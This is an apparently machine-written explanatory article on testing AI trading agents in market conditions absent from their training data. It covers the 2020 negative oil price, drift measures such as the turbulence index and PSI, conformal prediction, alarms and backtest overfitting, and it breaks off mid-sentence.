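# Testing financial AI agents on conditions absent from their training data

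## What is a financial agent, and which conditions are absent from its training?

A financial agent is an AI system that chooses or executes financial actions over a series of steps, with some autonomy. Researchers have mostly studied agents that trade shares, futures or cryptocurrencies. Unlike a conventional trading algorithm, which follows rules written by a programmer, an agent gets its behaviour largely from training on past data. Markets regularly produce conditions absent from that data, such as a price fall deeper than any on record or a data feed that delivers nonsense. Good results on familiar data are weak evidence of how an agent will behave in those conditions. Testing for this requires knowing what kind of system the agent is, what its training contained, and how to measure a good or bad result.

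### Two kinds of agent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Developers train a policy by replaying years of market data to it. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a description of the current situation into an action. After each step, the training code computes a reward, commonly the change in the portfolio's value minus trading costs, and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.

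Suppose such a policy manages a $10,000 portfolio of cash and a single stock. At the close of trading, software computes the inputs: the stock's last 60 daily log returns (the logarithm of each day's price divided by the previous day's price), its recent volatility, and the current holding, 40% of the portfolio. The network takes these numbers and outputs a target holding of 60%. Order software then sends a buy order for the difference, $2,000. No step uses text, and whatever the network encodes about markets comes from the price history it trained on and its designers' choices.

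An agent built on a large language model (LLM) works from text. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of 15 academic designs, adopts a definition of the financial LLM agent as an autonomous system that uses a language model's reasoning for trading tasks such as market prediction, portfolio optimisation and risk assessment. The review separates trader agents, which decide to buy, hold or sell, from "alpha miners", which search text and figures for predictive signals and often supply them to a trader agent. Recent designs divide the work among roles: analysts summarise news and prices, researchers and managers weigh the summaries, and a trader chooses an action. Code has been released for seven of the 15 designs, but none of it includes the part that would send an order to an exchange.

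CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* describes a system that covers the complete chain from collecting news to placing orders. A hydrologist with no trading experience built it with an AI coding tool. It trades on prediction markets, where a contract pays out if a stated event happens. The system collects news from feeds, web searches and social media, and an LLM reads it and estimates the probability of the event. Other code then compares the estimate with the market price, sets the size of the position using the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of capital to stake on a favourable bet, and sends the order to an exchange.

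A hypothetical example shows how much the size of an order can depend on the LLM's interpretation of news. A contract that pays $1 trades at 50 cents, and the LLM estimates a 60% probability that it will pay. The Kelly formula for this type of contract is (p − q)/(1 − q), where p is the estimated probability and q is the price, so the system stakes 0.10/0.50, or 20% of its capital. If the LLM had estimated 55% from the same news, the system would have staked 10%, half as much.

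### Deployment in late 2026

Retail investors have the easiest access to financial agents. In late September 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood began opening trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). In a demonstration that Roberts saw, a customer could choose among OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The customer then types an instruction in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford stock, or sets up a "Loop" that checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold. The agent has a dedicated account, and users can limit how much it trades at a time and require approval before each transaction.

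By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts through a more technical version that Robinhood released in May. That is about 0.5% of its customers, and the count predates the simpler product, so it is a sign of early interest but weak evidence of eventual use. Roberts also writes that agents are "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) gives the same number as tool queries, which would include requests for prices or balances as well as orders. TradingPedia's version is more plausible because 30 million a day across 150,000 accounts is 200 per account, which is a great many trades but an ordinary number of look-ups for software that runs all day.

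Professional traders, however, expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, as St. Clair (2026) reported in November in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes large firms that use LLMs to parse news, draft memos and detect fraud, but keep a "human in the loop" when real money is traded. In April, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, quoted in CNA's commentary, concluded that the financial system had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though it expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". The hydrologist objects that the committee watches regulated firms, while people like him report to nobody. He has a point that such people go uncounted, but his own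 case doesn't show how much money their systems move.

So access is widespread, but use is still limited, and humans still control most professional money. These figures cover LLM agents. Trading firms publish little about the reinforcement learning policies they may run.

### Distribution shift

An agent receives inputs x, and y is the outcome relevant to its task, such as tomorrow's return. The training data follow a joint distribution that factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), where P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs and P(y|x) describes how likely each outcome is for a given input. Distribution shift is a change in the joint distribution between training and use, and either factor can change alone. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it was absent from the training data or very improbable under their distribution.

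The oil market of early 2020 provides an example of each. The figures come from *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), an interim staff report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. The report covers futures on West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the benchmark grade of US crude oil. A future is a contract to deliver or receive a good at a set price on a later date.

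Between 2 January and 16 March 2020, the WTI price fell from $61.18 to $28.70 a barrel as the pandemic cut demand, and volatility over the preceding 90 days rose to extreme levels. An agent trained on the calmer markets of 2019 would have received inputs of a size that was rare or absent in its training data, which is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs. The rule it had learned about what follows a large fall might still have been right, but it would have had few cases to learn from.

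On 13 April, the oil exporters of OPEC Plus announced a cut of 9.7 million barrels a day, the largest in history. A supply cut ordinarily supports the price, but WTI kept falling, from $22.76 before the agreement to $18.27 at the close on 17 April, because the cuts would begin only in May and demand had already collapsed. For an agent whose inputs were prices and headlines, this was a change in P(y|x), because a familiar input was followed by a different outcome than usual.

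However, the label depends on which variables x includes. Storage at Cushing, Oklahoma, where sellers deliver WTI oil, was close to full by March. If an agent had received storage levels as an input, the same week would count as a change in P(x), because it was true throughout that full tanks and weak demand push the price down. Many apparent changes in P(y|x) likewise come from a variable that nobody thought to include. A single week of prices also cannot show whether the distribution changed, since one surprising outcome could be bad luck under the same distribution.

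### Four kinds of absent condition

For the purposes of testing it helps to divide absent conditions further, because an agent should respond to them in different ways.

A rare event of a known type is a more extreme version of something in the training data. Any long record of share prices includes sharp falls, but a given training set may include none on the scale of the 2010 Flash Crash, which briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars of value. The agent has to extrapolate from smaller falls, but its designers can at least tell in which direction.

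A market regime is a period in which returns, volatility and correlations behave in a broadly stable way, such as a bull or a bear market. One regime can replace another without any single dramatic day, and the new one lasts. For example, oil at Midland in western Texas used to sell for well below the price of oil at Cushing because there were too few pipelines between the two. New pipelines removed most of the constraint, and CFTC staff note that the gap has narrowed since 2018. An agent that had learned to bet on the gap returning to its old width would have slowly lost money, even though prices looked ordinary every day.

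An edge case breaks an assumption in the code or the model, for example that a price is positive, that a market opens on weekdays, or that a buyer can lose no more than the purchase price. People often overlook these assumptions because they came with a formula or a data type and nobody chose them deliberately. More training data of the usual sort will not reveal them.

Data can be faulty even when the market is behaving normally. A feed may repeat yesterday's price, drop a decimal point or stop sending data. For an LLM agent, faulty data also includes false text. Wang and Saxena cite the fake press release of 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes.

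An edge case can look identical to faulty data, but an agent should act on the edge case and ignore the faulty data. If a price of −$37 arrives from a market that has never traded below zero, the sensible guess is that the feed has failed, and many data-cleaning routines would delete the price. If the price is real, deleting it is the worst response.

### The negative oil price of 20 April 2020

The WTI crude oil future for delivery in May 2020 settled at −$37.63 a barrel on 20 April, according to a CFTC staff report. This was the contract's first negative price since trading began in 1983, according to the US Energy Information Administration's note *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices*.

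The contract's terms were the cause. Anyone still holding it at expiry on 21 April would have to take delivery of 1,000 barrels per contract at Cushing, where there was hardly any storage available. Most traders had closed their positions in time, but 108,593 contracts remained open at the start of the session, far more than usual so close to expiry. The session opened at $17.73. The price fell below zero at about 2:08 p.m. New York time, which meant that holders could pay someone else to take over the obligation. It reached −$39.55 twenty minutes later and its low of −$40.32 at 2:29. Every other delivery month settled above zero that day, and the May contract itself settled at $10.01 the next day.

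The policy described earlier takes log returns as inputs. If it had been trading oil, the log return from the opening price to the settlement price would have been ln(−37.63/17.73), which has no real value because it is the logarithm of a negative number. Numerical software typically returns "not a number", which usually spreads through every later calculation until the network's output is meaningless too. What order the system places, if any, then depends on the code around the network.

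Switching to simple percentage returns does not fix this. From $17.73 to −$37.63 the simple return is −312%, so the buyer of one contract lost $55,360 on oil priced at $17,730. A risk rule that assumes a purchase can lose at most 100% fails here. From −$37.63 to the next day's $10.01, the formula gives −127%, although the price rose by $47.64. Only changes in dollars remain meaningful for both positive and negative prices.

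Option pricing had the same problem. The Black 76 model, a standard formula for options on futures, uses ln(F/K), where F is the futures price and K is the price at which the option's holder can trade. It assumes that F is lognormally distributed, so it gives negative prices zero probability at any level of volatility. The older Bachelier model uses the difference F − K and a volatility in dollars, so it can handle negative values. The exchange's clearing house had announced on 8 April that it might change models. CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020) put the change into effect on 22 April, two days after the price had gone negative, and its *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020) reversed it from 31 August.

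The event was foreseeable. Spot prices for natural gas in western Texas had fallen below zero in March 2019, and prices in a European electricity market did the same that May. In a notice that CFTC staff date to 15 April, CME Group (2020) told firms that its systems supported negative prices as standard and that firms could try out negative oil prices in a test environment. Some firms did not prepare in time. The CFTC (2021) found that Interactive Brokers, a large brokerage, had been on notice that prices could go negative but had not configured its trading system to handle them. Customers could not see the negative prices or enter orders at them, and the system did not correctly enforce the firm's margin requirements, the minimum funds a customer must hold against a position. Customers lost more than $82.57 million by the firm's first count. The firm compensated them and paid a $1.75 million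 penalty.

The failure in that case was in ordinary software and involved no AI agent, but agents trade through ordinary software too. An LLM can read "−37.63", and perhaps explain it correctly, but still call a position-sizing tool that cannot accept it or send an order that the broker's system rejects. Testing the model alone would miss these failures.

### When is a condition really absent?

If a policy was trained on WTI prices from 1983 to 2019, its developer can easily establish that negative prices were absent from its training, because the lowest price in the dataset is above zero. Absence is harder to establish when every input lies within its historical range and only the combination is new. Researchers therefore use measures of distance from the training data, which the developer can compute because the dataset is available.

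It is usually impossible to look up which conditions are absent from an LLM's training data, because developers of commercial models do not publish the full text. That text almost certainly includes newspaper reports, textbooks and official inquiries about past crises. If it includes web text from after 2020, it very probably describes the negative oil price many times, along with the explanation and the next day's price. Replaying 20 April 2020 tests the policy on an absent condition, but for the LLM it may mostly test recall. Researchers have found evidence that models do memorise market history.

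The usual remedy is to test on events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The training data are then likely to omit the specific event, but they may still describe many others of the same kind. A model trained on accounts of dozens of crashes can draw on them in the next one. Cutoffs also differ between models, so when a Robinhood customer switches models, the list of events that count as new may change.

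Conversely, a condition is not familiar to a model just because the training corpus describes it. Most accounts of a crash are written afterwards by people who know how it ended, and they seldom contain the sequence of quotes, rumours and partly filled orders that a trader faced at the time. A model may explain the events of April 2020 very well but have had no practice in holding a position through them. For an LLM, it is therefore safer to specify what is absent (the episode, the type of event, or experience of acting in it) than to call a condition "unseen".

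### Return, risk and skill

Tests of trading agents report a few measures, defined here with a hypothetical example. In the example, an agent starts with $100 and trades for six months. Cash earns no interest, so the risk-free rate is zero.

| Month | Market return | Agent's return | Agent's portfolio at month end |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | +3% | +6% | $106.0 |
| February | +1% | 0% | $106.0 |
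| March | +4% | +8% | $114.5 |
| April | −6% | −11% | $101.9 |
| May | −4% | −8% | $93.7 |
| June | +8% | +17% | $109.7 |

The return over the whole period is the change in value divided by the starting value. The agent returned 9.7% and the market returned 5.4%, so the agent looks clearly better on this measure.

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low. The agent's portfolio fell from $114.5 in March to $93.7 in May, a drawdown of 18.1%, compared with 9.8% for the market.

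The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate by volatility, the standard deviation of returns. The agent's monthly returns average 2% with a standard deviation of 10.5%, and the market's average 1% with a standard deviation of 5.2%, so both have a monthly ratio of about 0.19. Analysts commonly multiply a monthly ratio by the square root of 12 to express it per year. This gives about 0.66 for both, so the agent earned no more than the market per unit of risk.

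Alpha and beta separate the return that came from exposure to the market from the return that did not. To estimate them, one fits the line r = α + βm + ε to the monthly figures, where r is the agent's return, m is the market's return (both measured above the risk-free rate) and ε is what remains unexplained. Beta, the slope, is the covariance of r and m divided by the variance of m. Here it equals 2, so the agent's return tended to move twice as far as the market's in either direction, much like that of an investor who bought the index with borrowed money. Alpha is the average return after subtracting the part due to market exposure, and people often read it as skill. Here it is 2% − 2 × 1%, or zero. This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only six observations. Its standard error is about half a percentage point a month, so the same figures could have come from an agent with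 modest skill or from one that was slowly losing money.

If the test had stopped at the end of March, it would have shown a 14.5% return, no drawdown and an annualised Sharpe ratio of 3.9.

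## How can the distance between a market condition and the training data be measured?

A developer who has an agent's training data can calculate how far today's market is from it, and software can repeat the calculation while the agent trades. Some methods score a single day, others compare a batch of recent days with the training data, and conformal prediction uses the model's forecast errors. Any of these measures can trigger an alarm, but showing that the alarm comes in time, or that acting on it saves money, is harder.

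### The turbulence index

Kritzman and Li (2010), in *Skulls, Financial Turbulence, and Risk Management*, measured how unusual a day's returns are as a set. Their index rises with extreme price moves, but also when assets that usually move together part ways, or the reverse. It is nearly identical to the Mahalanobis distance, which dates from work in the 1920s on human skulls:

d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

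Here y is the list of the day's returns, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of returns in the reference data. For two assets with average returns of zero, the formula becomes (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²), where each z is a return divided by that asset's usual volatility and ρ is the correlation.

Suppose stocks have a daily volatility of 1% and bonds 0.5%, with a correlation of −0.3. If stocks fall 3% and bonds rise 1%, the z values are −3 and 2, and the squared Mahalanobis distance d² is (9 − 3.6 + 4)/0.91, or about 10.3. If stocks fall 3% and bonds also fall 1%, d² is (9 + 3.6 + 4)/0.91, or about 18.2. The moves are the same size in both cases, but the second combination is much more unusual because bonds tended to rise when stocks fell.

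If returns followed a normal distribution, a score above 10.3 would occur about once in 175 trading days and a score above 18.2 about once in 36 years. Real markets produce extreme days far more often, so it is safer to base the alarm threshold on the index's own history. The 30-stock trading agent in *A Novel Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Automated Stock Trading System* (2022) stops trading when the index exceeds the 90th percentile of its past values. That threshold flags a tenth of past days, or about 25 a year, which is too many for most of them to count as new.

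The index also ignores direction. If stocks rose 3% and bonds rose 1%, d² would again be 18.2. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025), which presents an older design, the agent sells every share when the index is above the threshold, on the assumption that all prices will fall. Kritzman and Li's findings partly support this. Returns to risk were, on average, substantially lower in turbulent periods, and turbulence typically lasted for weeks. But an agent that sells everything after a sharp rise may be selling for no reason.

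The choice of reference data matters as much as the formula. *When market boundaries weaken* (2026) estimates the mean and covariance from a rolling window of recent days, which suits a study of sudden changes. A rolling window measures distance from the recent market, but an agent's training data may be much older. If the correlation between stocks and bonds turned positive and stayed positive for two years, a rolling index would return to normal levels once the window had filled with data from the new regime, but a policy trained only on the old regime would be as unprepared as on the first day. The policy's monitor therefore needs a reference set that changes only when the developer retrains the policy.

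With many assets, the covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate. It has 465 distinct entries for 30 shares and 5,050 for 100. With 100 shares and 60 days of data, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so d² cannot be computed. With 30 shares and 60 days, d² can be computed but is misleading. Even if returns are normally distributed and their distribution has not changed, d² averages 64 for a new day but 29.5 for the 60 reference days. A threshold at the 90th percentile of the reference days would therefore flag roughly nine in ten ordinary new days. A longer history helps, as does Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which *When market boundaries weaken* uses to blend the estimated matrix with a simpler and more stable one.

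### Comparing whole periods

Banks that score loan applicants have a similar problem, because they can measure a scorecard's accuracy only once they know who has repaid. As an early indication they compare today's applicants with those in the development data, often with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a variable into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where e is the share of the reference data in a bin and a is the share of recent data.

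Suppose 60% of the days in an agent's training data had low volatility, 30% medium and 10% high, and the shares in recent months were 40%, 35% and 25%. The three terms are 0.081, 0.008 and 0.137, so the PSI is about 0.23. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, specifies a monitor for a stock-ranking model that calls for a retraining review above 0.20, which this example would trigger, and a cut in risk above 0.50. These levels have no live track record.

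Fixed levels like these ignore sample size. With ten bins, 90 independent daily observations and a large reference set, the PSI averages about 0.1 even when nothing has changed, because so few days fall in each bin. The PSI also measures only one variable at a time, so if the correlation between stocks and bonds changed from −0.3 to +0.3 while their volatilities stayed the same, the PSI of each would remain near zero. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that such measures also cannot distinguish a real shift in the population from a characteristic that was always unstable.

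A classifier test can examine all the variables together. The developer mixes equal numbers of training days and recent days, labels each by its origin, and trains a classifier on part of the mixture to predict the label. If the two sets are indistinguishable, the classifier should be right about half the time on the remaining days. If it gets 120 of 200 right, the binomial test described in *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) puts the probability of doing at least that well by chance at about 0.3%. The test treats days as independent, but volatile days come in clusters, so the evidence of a difference is weaker than that figure implies. The developer must also leave out variables that reveal the date. A share price that has drifted from $50 to $200 would let the classifier separate the periods perfectly even if the market behaved the same way in both.

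The test requires a batch of new data and a newly trained classifier each time, so it is too slow for a flash crash, but it can help with diagnosis afterwards. *Failing Loudly* (2018) ranks the new samples by how confidently the classifier assigns them to the new period, so a person can inspect the most anomalous ones. The ranking does not show whether any single sample is out-of-distribution.

A detected shift may also be harmless. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain prediction tasks on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020. A classifier test, the PSI and a third shift measure all detected a shift in every task. The models produced sets of likely answers, and the share of sets that contained the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another.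 The size of the measured shift was almost unrelated to the size of this fall (rank correlation of at most 0.19). How much a model relied on its single most important input predicted the fall better (rank correlation of 0.83), although there were only eight tasks and none was financial. This is plausible, since a model should do worst when the input that shifted is the one it depends on, and a distance computed from the data alone doesn't measure that dependence.

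### Intervals that should cover 90% of outcomes

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors to turn any forecast into an interval with a stated coverage rate, the share of outcomes that should fall inside. Suppose a developer sets aside 99 days that the model did not train on, computes the absolute forecast error for each, and sorts the errors. The 90th smallest becomes the margin on either side of the next forecast. If the next day comes from the same distribution as the 99 and the order of the days is irrelevant, a property called exchangeability, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It then has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the outcome inside the interval. The coverage rate also holds for a bad model, but the intervals will be wide.

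This argument fails under distribution shift, because errors in a new market may be larger than nearly all of the 99. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that it can fail even if difficult days only become more common. If an interval covers 92% of outcomes on calm days and 72% on stressed days, and one day in ten is stressed, overall coverage is 90%. If half the days become stressed, overall coverage drops to 82%.

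One repair gives more weight to calibration days that resemble the new conditions. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), this restores valid coverage when only the input distribution has changed and the weights are correct. For gradual drift, the usual choice is to give recent errors more weight.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its target miss rate, α, after every outcome, so it needs no estimate of the shift. In a version used in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage* (Han and Lin, 2026), α starts at 0.10. Each miss lowers it by 0.0045, which widens later intervals, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. The two adjustments balance when one outcome in ten is a miss, so coverage over a long period returns to about 90%. However, the correction is slow, and eleven misses in a row would lower α only to about 0.05. It also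 restores only average coverage, so years of slightly wide intervals can offset a month of very poor coverage.

Han and Lin forecast the next day's trading range, the logarithm of the day's highest price divided by its lowest, for 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large US stocks from 2012 to 2025. Their standard method calibrated prediction intervals on the latest 250 forecast errors. Overall, the intervals contained 90.0% of the actual ranges in both groups, as intended. But on the 156 days that followed a close of 30 or more in the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, they contained only 75.8% for the funds and 77.6% for the stocks. An agent that sized its positions from these intervals would have seen ranges outside them on nearly a quarter of those days.

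They then varied which past errors the method could use:

| Errors used for calibration | Funds, stressed days | Stocks, stressed days |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 250, fixed α | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| Latest 250, adaptive α | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Latest 125 plus a sample of older errors from the same VIX band, adaptive α | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Latest 125 plus all older errors from the same VIX band, adaptive α | 90.1% | 90.9% |

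Adaptation alone recovered five or six percentage points. Using stored errors from earlier crises recovered more, because a 250-day window often contained few or no errors from the last crisis. When stress returned, the older errors in the sample had a median age of about 2,900 trading days, or more than 11 years. The sample also widened the intervals by about 30% on stressed days. These figures are uncertain because the 156 days belong to only 13 episodes, and the 95% interval for the funds' 75.8% runs from 62.8% to 87.0%. The method also requires a similar crisis to have happened before, because a new kind of crisis has no stored errors.

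Restored coverage can also be useless. On the three tasks that shift damaged most, Lee found that adaptive conformal inference recovered between 47.5 and 71.8 percentage points of coverage, but on one of them it did so by listing between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible answers. For a trading agent, the equivalent would be an interval wide enough to include both a large gain and a large loss, which would still be a reason not to trade.

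### What a distance on inputs misses

The turbulence index, the PSI and the classifier test usually run on inputs alone, in which case they can detect a change in P(x) but not one in P(y|x), where familiar inputs lead to different outcomes. Suppose a market is in one of two regimes, and let δ be the total variation distance between their input distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Sanderink shows that a detector that receives only inputs, or scores computed from them, can reach a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates in the two regimes) of at most (1 + δ)/2. With δ = 0.2 that is 60%. With δ = 0 it is 50%, the same as tossing a coin, regardless of the detector's design or how many shares it monitors. Sanderink acknowledges that the underlying point was already familiar in research on data streams.

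The bound matters because a model can fail in a market that looks ordinary. Sanderink's model ranked up to 100 US shares with exposure to AI. Its rankings lost their predictive value in 2021 and again in 2024, without a matching rise in volatility. A second model predicted the error on each share from input data, and Sanderink averaged those predictions into a warning signal. The signal's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random bad day above a random good one, was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A signal built mainly from the rankings' recent realised accuracy reached 0.72.

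However, the model forecast returns over 20 trading days, so the monitor had to wait that long to measure the realised accuracy of each forecast. A version that scored forecasts after five days gave its warning a median of 25 trading days earlier. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in the inputs, in the outcomes and in the relation between them, P(y|x). A developer could use these tests to identify what kind of shift has occurred, but the tests of P(y|x) also need realised outcomes.

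A change shows up in the inputs only if the monitor includes a feature that reflects it, as with oil storage in April 2020. Adding every available feature doesn't solve this, because irrelevant features add noise that hides a real change.

The choice of features can even keep the alarm from going off. A turbulence index computed from log returns would have been "not a number" when the oil price went negative. In most programming languages, checking whether this value exceeds the threshold returns false, so the most unusual price in the contract's history would not have set off the alarm unless the programmer had added a separate check for invalid values.

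### Monitoring an LLM agent

All these methods need reference data, but the developer of an agent built on a commercial LLM does not have the training text and must rely on proxies. The simplest is whether an event falls after the knowledge cutoff. A developer can also compute the turbulence index against market history from before the cutoff, which shows whether the market is unusual but not whether the training text describes something similar. If the provider reveals the probabilities that the model assigns to words, low probabilities for the day's news may indicate unfamiliar material or just an odd writing style. Disagreement among repeated runs or among different models is another possible proxy, although models trained on much the same text can agree and all be wrong.

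There is little evidence yet on how well these proxies work as alarms in trading. Existing designs tend to monitor the market instead of the model. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) computes a market-state score outside the LLMs, whose parameters stay fixed, and uses it to adjust the weight of each agent's advice. Wang and Saxena list jumps in the VIX, simultaneous falls across assets and shifts in sentiment among the signals an agent should notice before a crash.

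A developer can apply conformal prediction to an LLM's forecasts without access to the training text, because the method needs only forecasts and outcomes. But the calibration days must come after the knowledge cutoff, because if the model has memorized earlier outcomes, its errors on those days will be too small and the resulting intervals too narrow. A new model therefore has few calibration days, and they may not include a crisis.

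### Acting on an alarm

An agent can respond to an alarm by abstaining, cutting its exposure or calling a person. Kritzman and Li report that reducing exposure in turbulent periods improved the performance of certain risky strategies. The evidence on learned agents is newer and more mixed.

*FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a reinforcement learning system for trading cryptocurrency futures with fivefold leverage. The system has several trading policies and a separate autoencoder for each type of market. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, in this case the market data of that type. A high reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar market, and the system then switches to a conservative policy. In simulated trading of four cryptocurrencies, the paper reports over 40% less risk than the runner-up among 12 other methods, along with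 higher profit. The risk figure is for the whole system, so detecting unfamiliar markets accounts for only part of the reduction, but the paper also reports that choosing policies with the autoencoders lowered the maximum drawdown.

Sanderink found a much worse trade-off in a simulation over data from 2016 to 2025. The full system stopped trading when its health score was low and adjusted position sizes for volatility and predicted error. It lowered the Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to 1.88, while the maximum drawdown in crises improved only from 7.4% to 6.7%. It stayed out of the market on 47% of days, and the paper's accuracy figures imply that the rankings were working on about half of those days. The simulation tested one model on one group of shares, and the model's ranking skill in the final 14 months fell short of the standard set in advance. Still, the result shows that abstaining can substantially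 reduce risk-adjusted returns when the underlying strategy is mostly profitable.

False alarms are the usual reason such measures are hard to use. *An Empirical Approach to Financial Crisis Indicators Based on Random Matrices* (2015) tested an indicator on 3,770 trading days and defined a crisis as a drawdown above a chosen size within 100 days. With the size set at 25%, the indicator caught all 268 crisis days but also gave 2,016 false alarms. It was on for 61% of the whole period, and only about 12% of its alarms were correct, so a person alerted each time would soon start ignoring it.

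Speed also limits the choice of response. Wang and Saxena argue that an agent needs a halt mechanism that doesn't wait for the LLM. They put the sufficient reaction time at about 10 seconds, even for daily trading. TradingAgents, a well-known design, takes over 240 seconds per decision, and a person may take even longer.

The developer also has to decide what "stop" means. On the day the oil price fell below zero, an agent that held a May contract and only stopped placing orders would have taken the full loss. Selling at once would have limited the loss, if someone was still willing to buy.

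## How much can past market data reveal?

A backtest, which simulates a strategy on past market data, is the most common test of a trading agent. It can show that an agent fails in conditions that have already occurred. It is much weaker evidence that an agent will succeed, because the data contains few crises and developers use the same data to choose among many versions of an agent. Most published tests of LLM agents are also too short to separate skill from luck.

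### Held-out periods, rolling windows and regimes

The simplest safeguard is a held-out period. A developer might train an agent on 2010 to 2019, use 2020 and 2021 to choose its settings, and test it once on 2022 and 2023. If the agent forecasts returns over 20 days, the periods should also be at least 20 days apart. Otherwise the outcomes for the last training days fall inside the next period.

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) give five reasons to distrust testing a strategy on held-out years. Market data are public, so the researcher may already have used those years. Even a researcher who has not used them knows roughly what happened, and is unlikely to design a strategy that buys bank shares in 2008. Splitting a short sample leaves too little data in each part. Reserving the latest years for testing keeps the most relevant data out of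 the strategy's design. Finally, the method ignores how many strategies the researcher tried. The second problem is especially serious for an LLM, which may have memorised the held-out years.

Rolling windows repeat a backtest at successive dates. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FINSABER, a test framework covering 2004 to 2024. In its main test, each window lasts a year, and a strategy can train on at most the two years before it. A reinforcement learning policy tested on 2008 had seen only 2006 and 2007, so its training data included no crisis on that scale. Rolling windows don't ensure this for an LLM, because the same model trades in every window and was trained on text from much later.

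Test windows can also overlap. In a second FINSABER test, each window lasts two years and starts one year after the previous one, so most years appear in two windows and there are fewer independent results than windows.

A third design splits the results by market regime. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tests LLM agents on Chinese shares in ten windows of about 43 trading days, labelled by the movement of the CSI 300 index, and in one long window of 548 days. One "near-flat" window runs from 25 July to 25 September 2024, when the index rose 0.07%. Such a label compares the index at the start and end of the window, so it can be "near-flat" even if the market fell sharply and recovered in between. Researchers also assign the labels afterwards, whereas an agent must trade without knowing which regime it is in.

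### Shares that left the market

Survivorship bias arises when a test includes only companies that still exist. Suppose 90 of 100 companies return 10% in a year and the other ten go bankrupt, wiping out their shareholders. An equal investment in all 100 loses 1%, but a test on the survivors shows a gain of 10%. The bias is especially damaging in tests of robustness, because many companies fail during crises, and leaving them out makes a crisis look milder.

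Li and colleagues cite estimates that survivorship bias distorts annual returns in fund studies by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. The distortion could be much larger for agents tested on a handful of shares such as Tesla and Amazon, which researchers chose after the companies had become famous successes. The remedy is a point-in-time universe, the list of shares an investor could have chosen from on each date. FINSABER uses historical membership lists of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market.

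Survivorship bias doesn't always undermine a study's conclusion. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) uses a current list of shares to test trading strategies found by LLMs, and the list includes only eight of the companies that left the market. This makes the strategies look better, but the study still reports a null result, so a complete list would probably have strengthened its conclusion.

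Survivorship bias can also enter through a model's training text. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) points out that companies that fail or disappear get less media coverage, and that this imbalance can give a model systematic preferences. Adding the missing companies back to the test corrects the returns but doesn't remove those preferences.

### The best of many attempts

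Data snooping means testing many strategies on the same data and reporting the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how much this can inflate a result. If a researcher tests ten independent strategies with no skill on one year of data, the best has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57. The expected best reaches 1 after testing seven such strategies on two years of data, or 45 on five years.

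An LLM agent has many settings that a developer can vary. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) lists the number of agents, rounds of debate, depth of memory, temperature (the randomness of the model's output) and wording of the prompts. Trying three prompts with three models produces nine versions, which exceeds the limit for two years of data if the versions behave independently.

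Repeated runs of the same model may not be independent. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, three of five runs with GPT-4.1 produced nearly identical best strategies. Picking the best of several similar runs inflates the result less than picking the best of several independent runs, but agreement between similar runs can also make a result look more certain than it is.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

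Bailey and colleagues proposed a way to measure how often choosing the best backtest leads to a bad choice. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the probability that the version with the best results in one part of the data ranks below the median version in the rest. They estimate it as follows:

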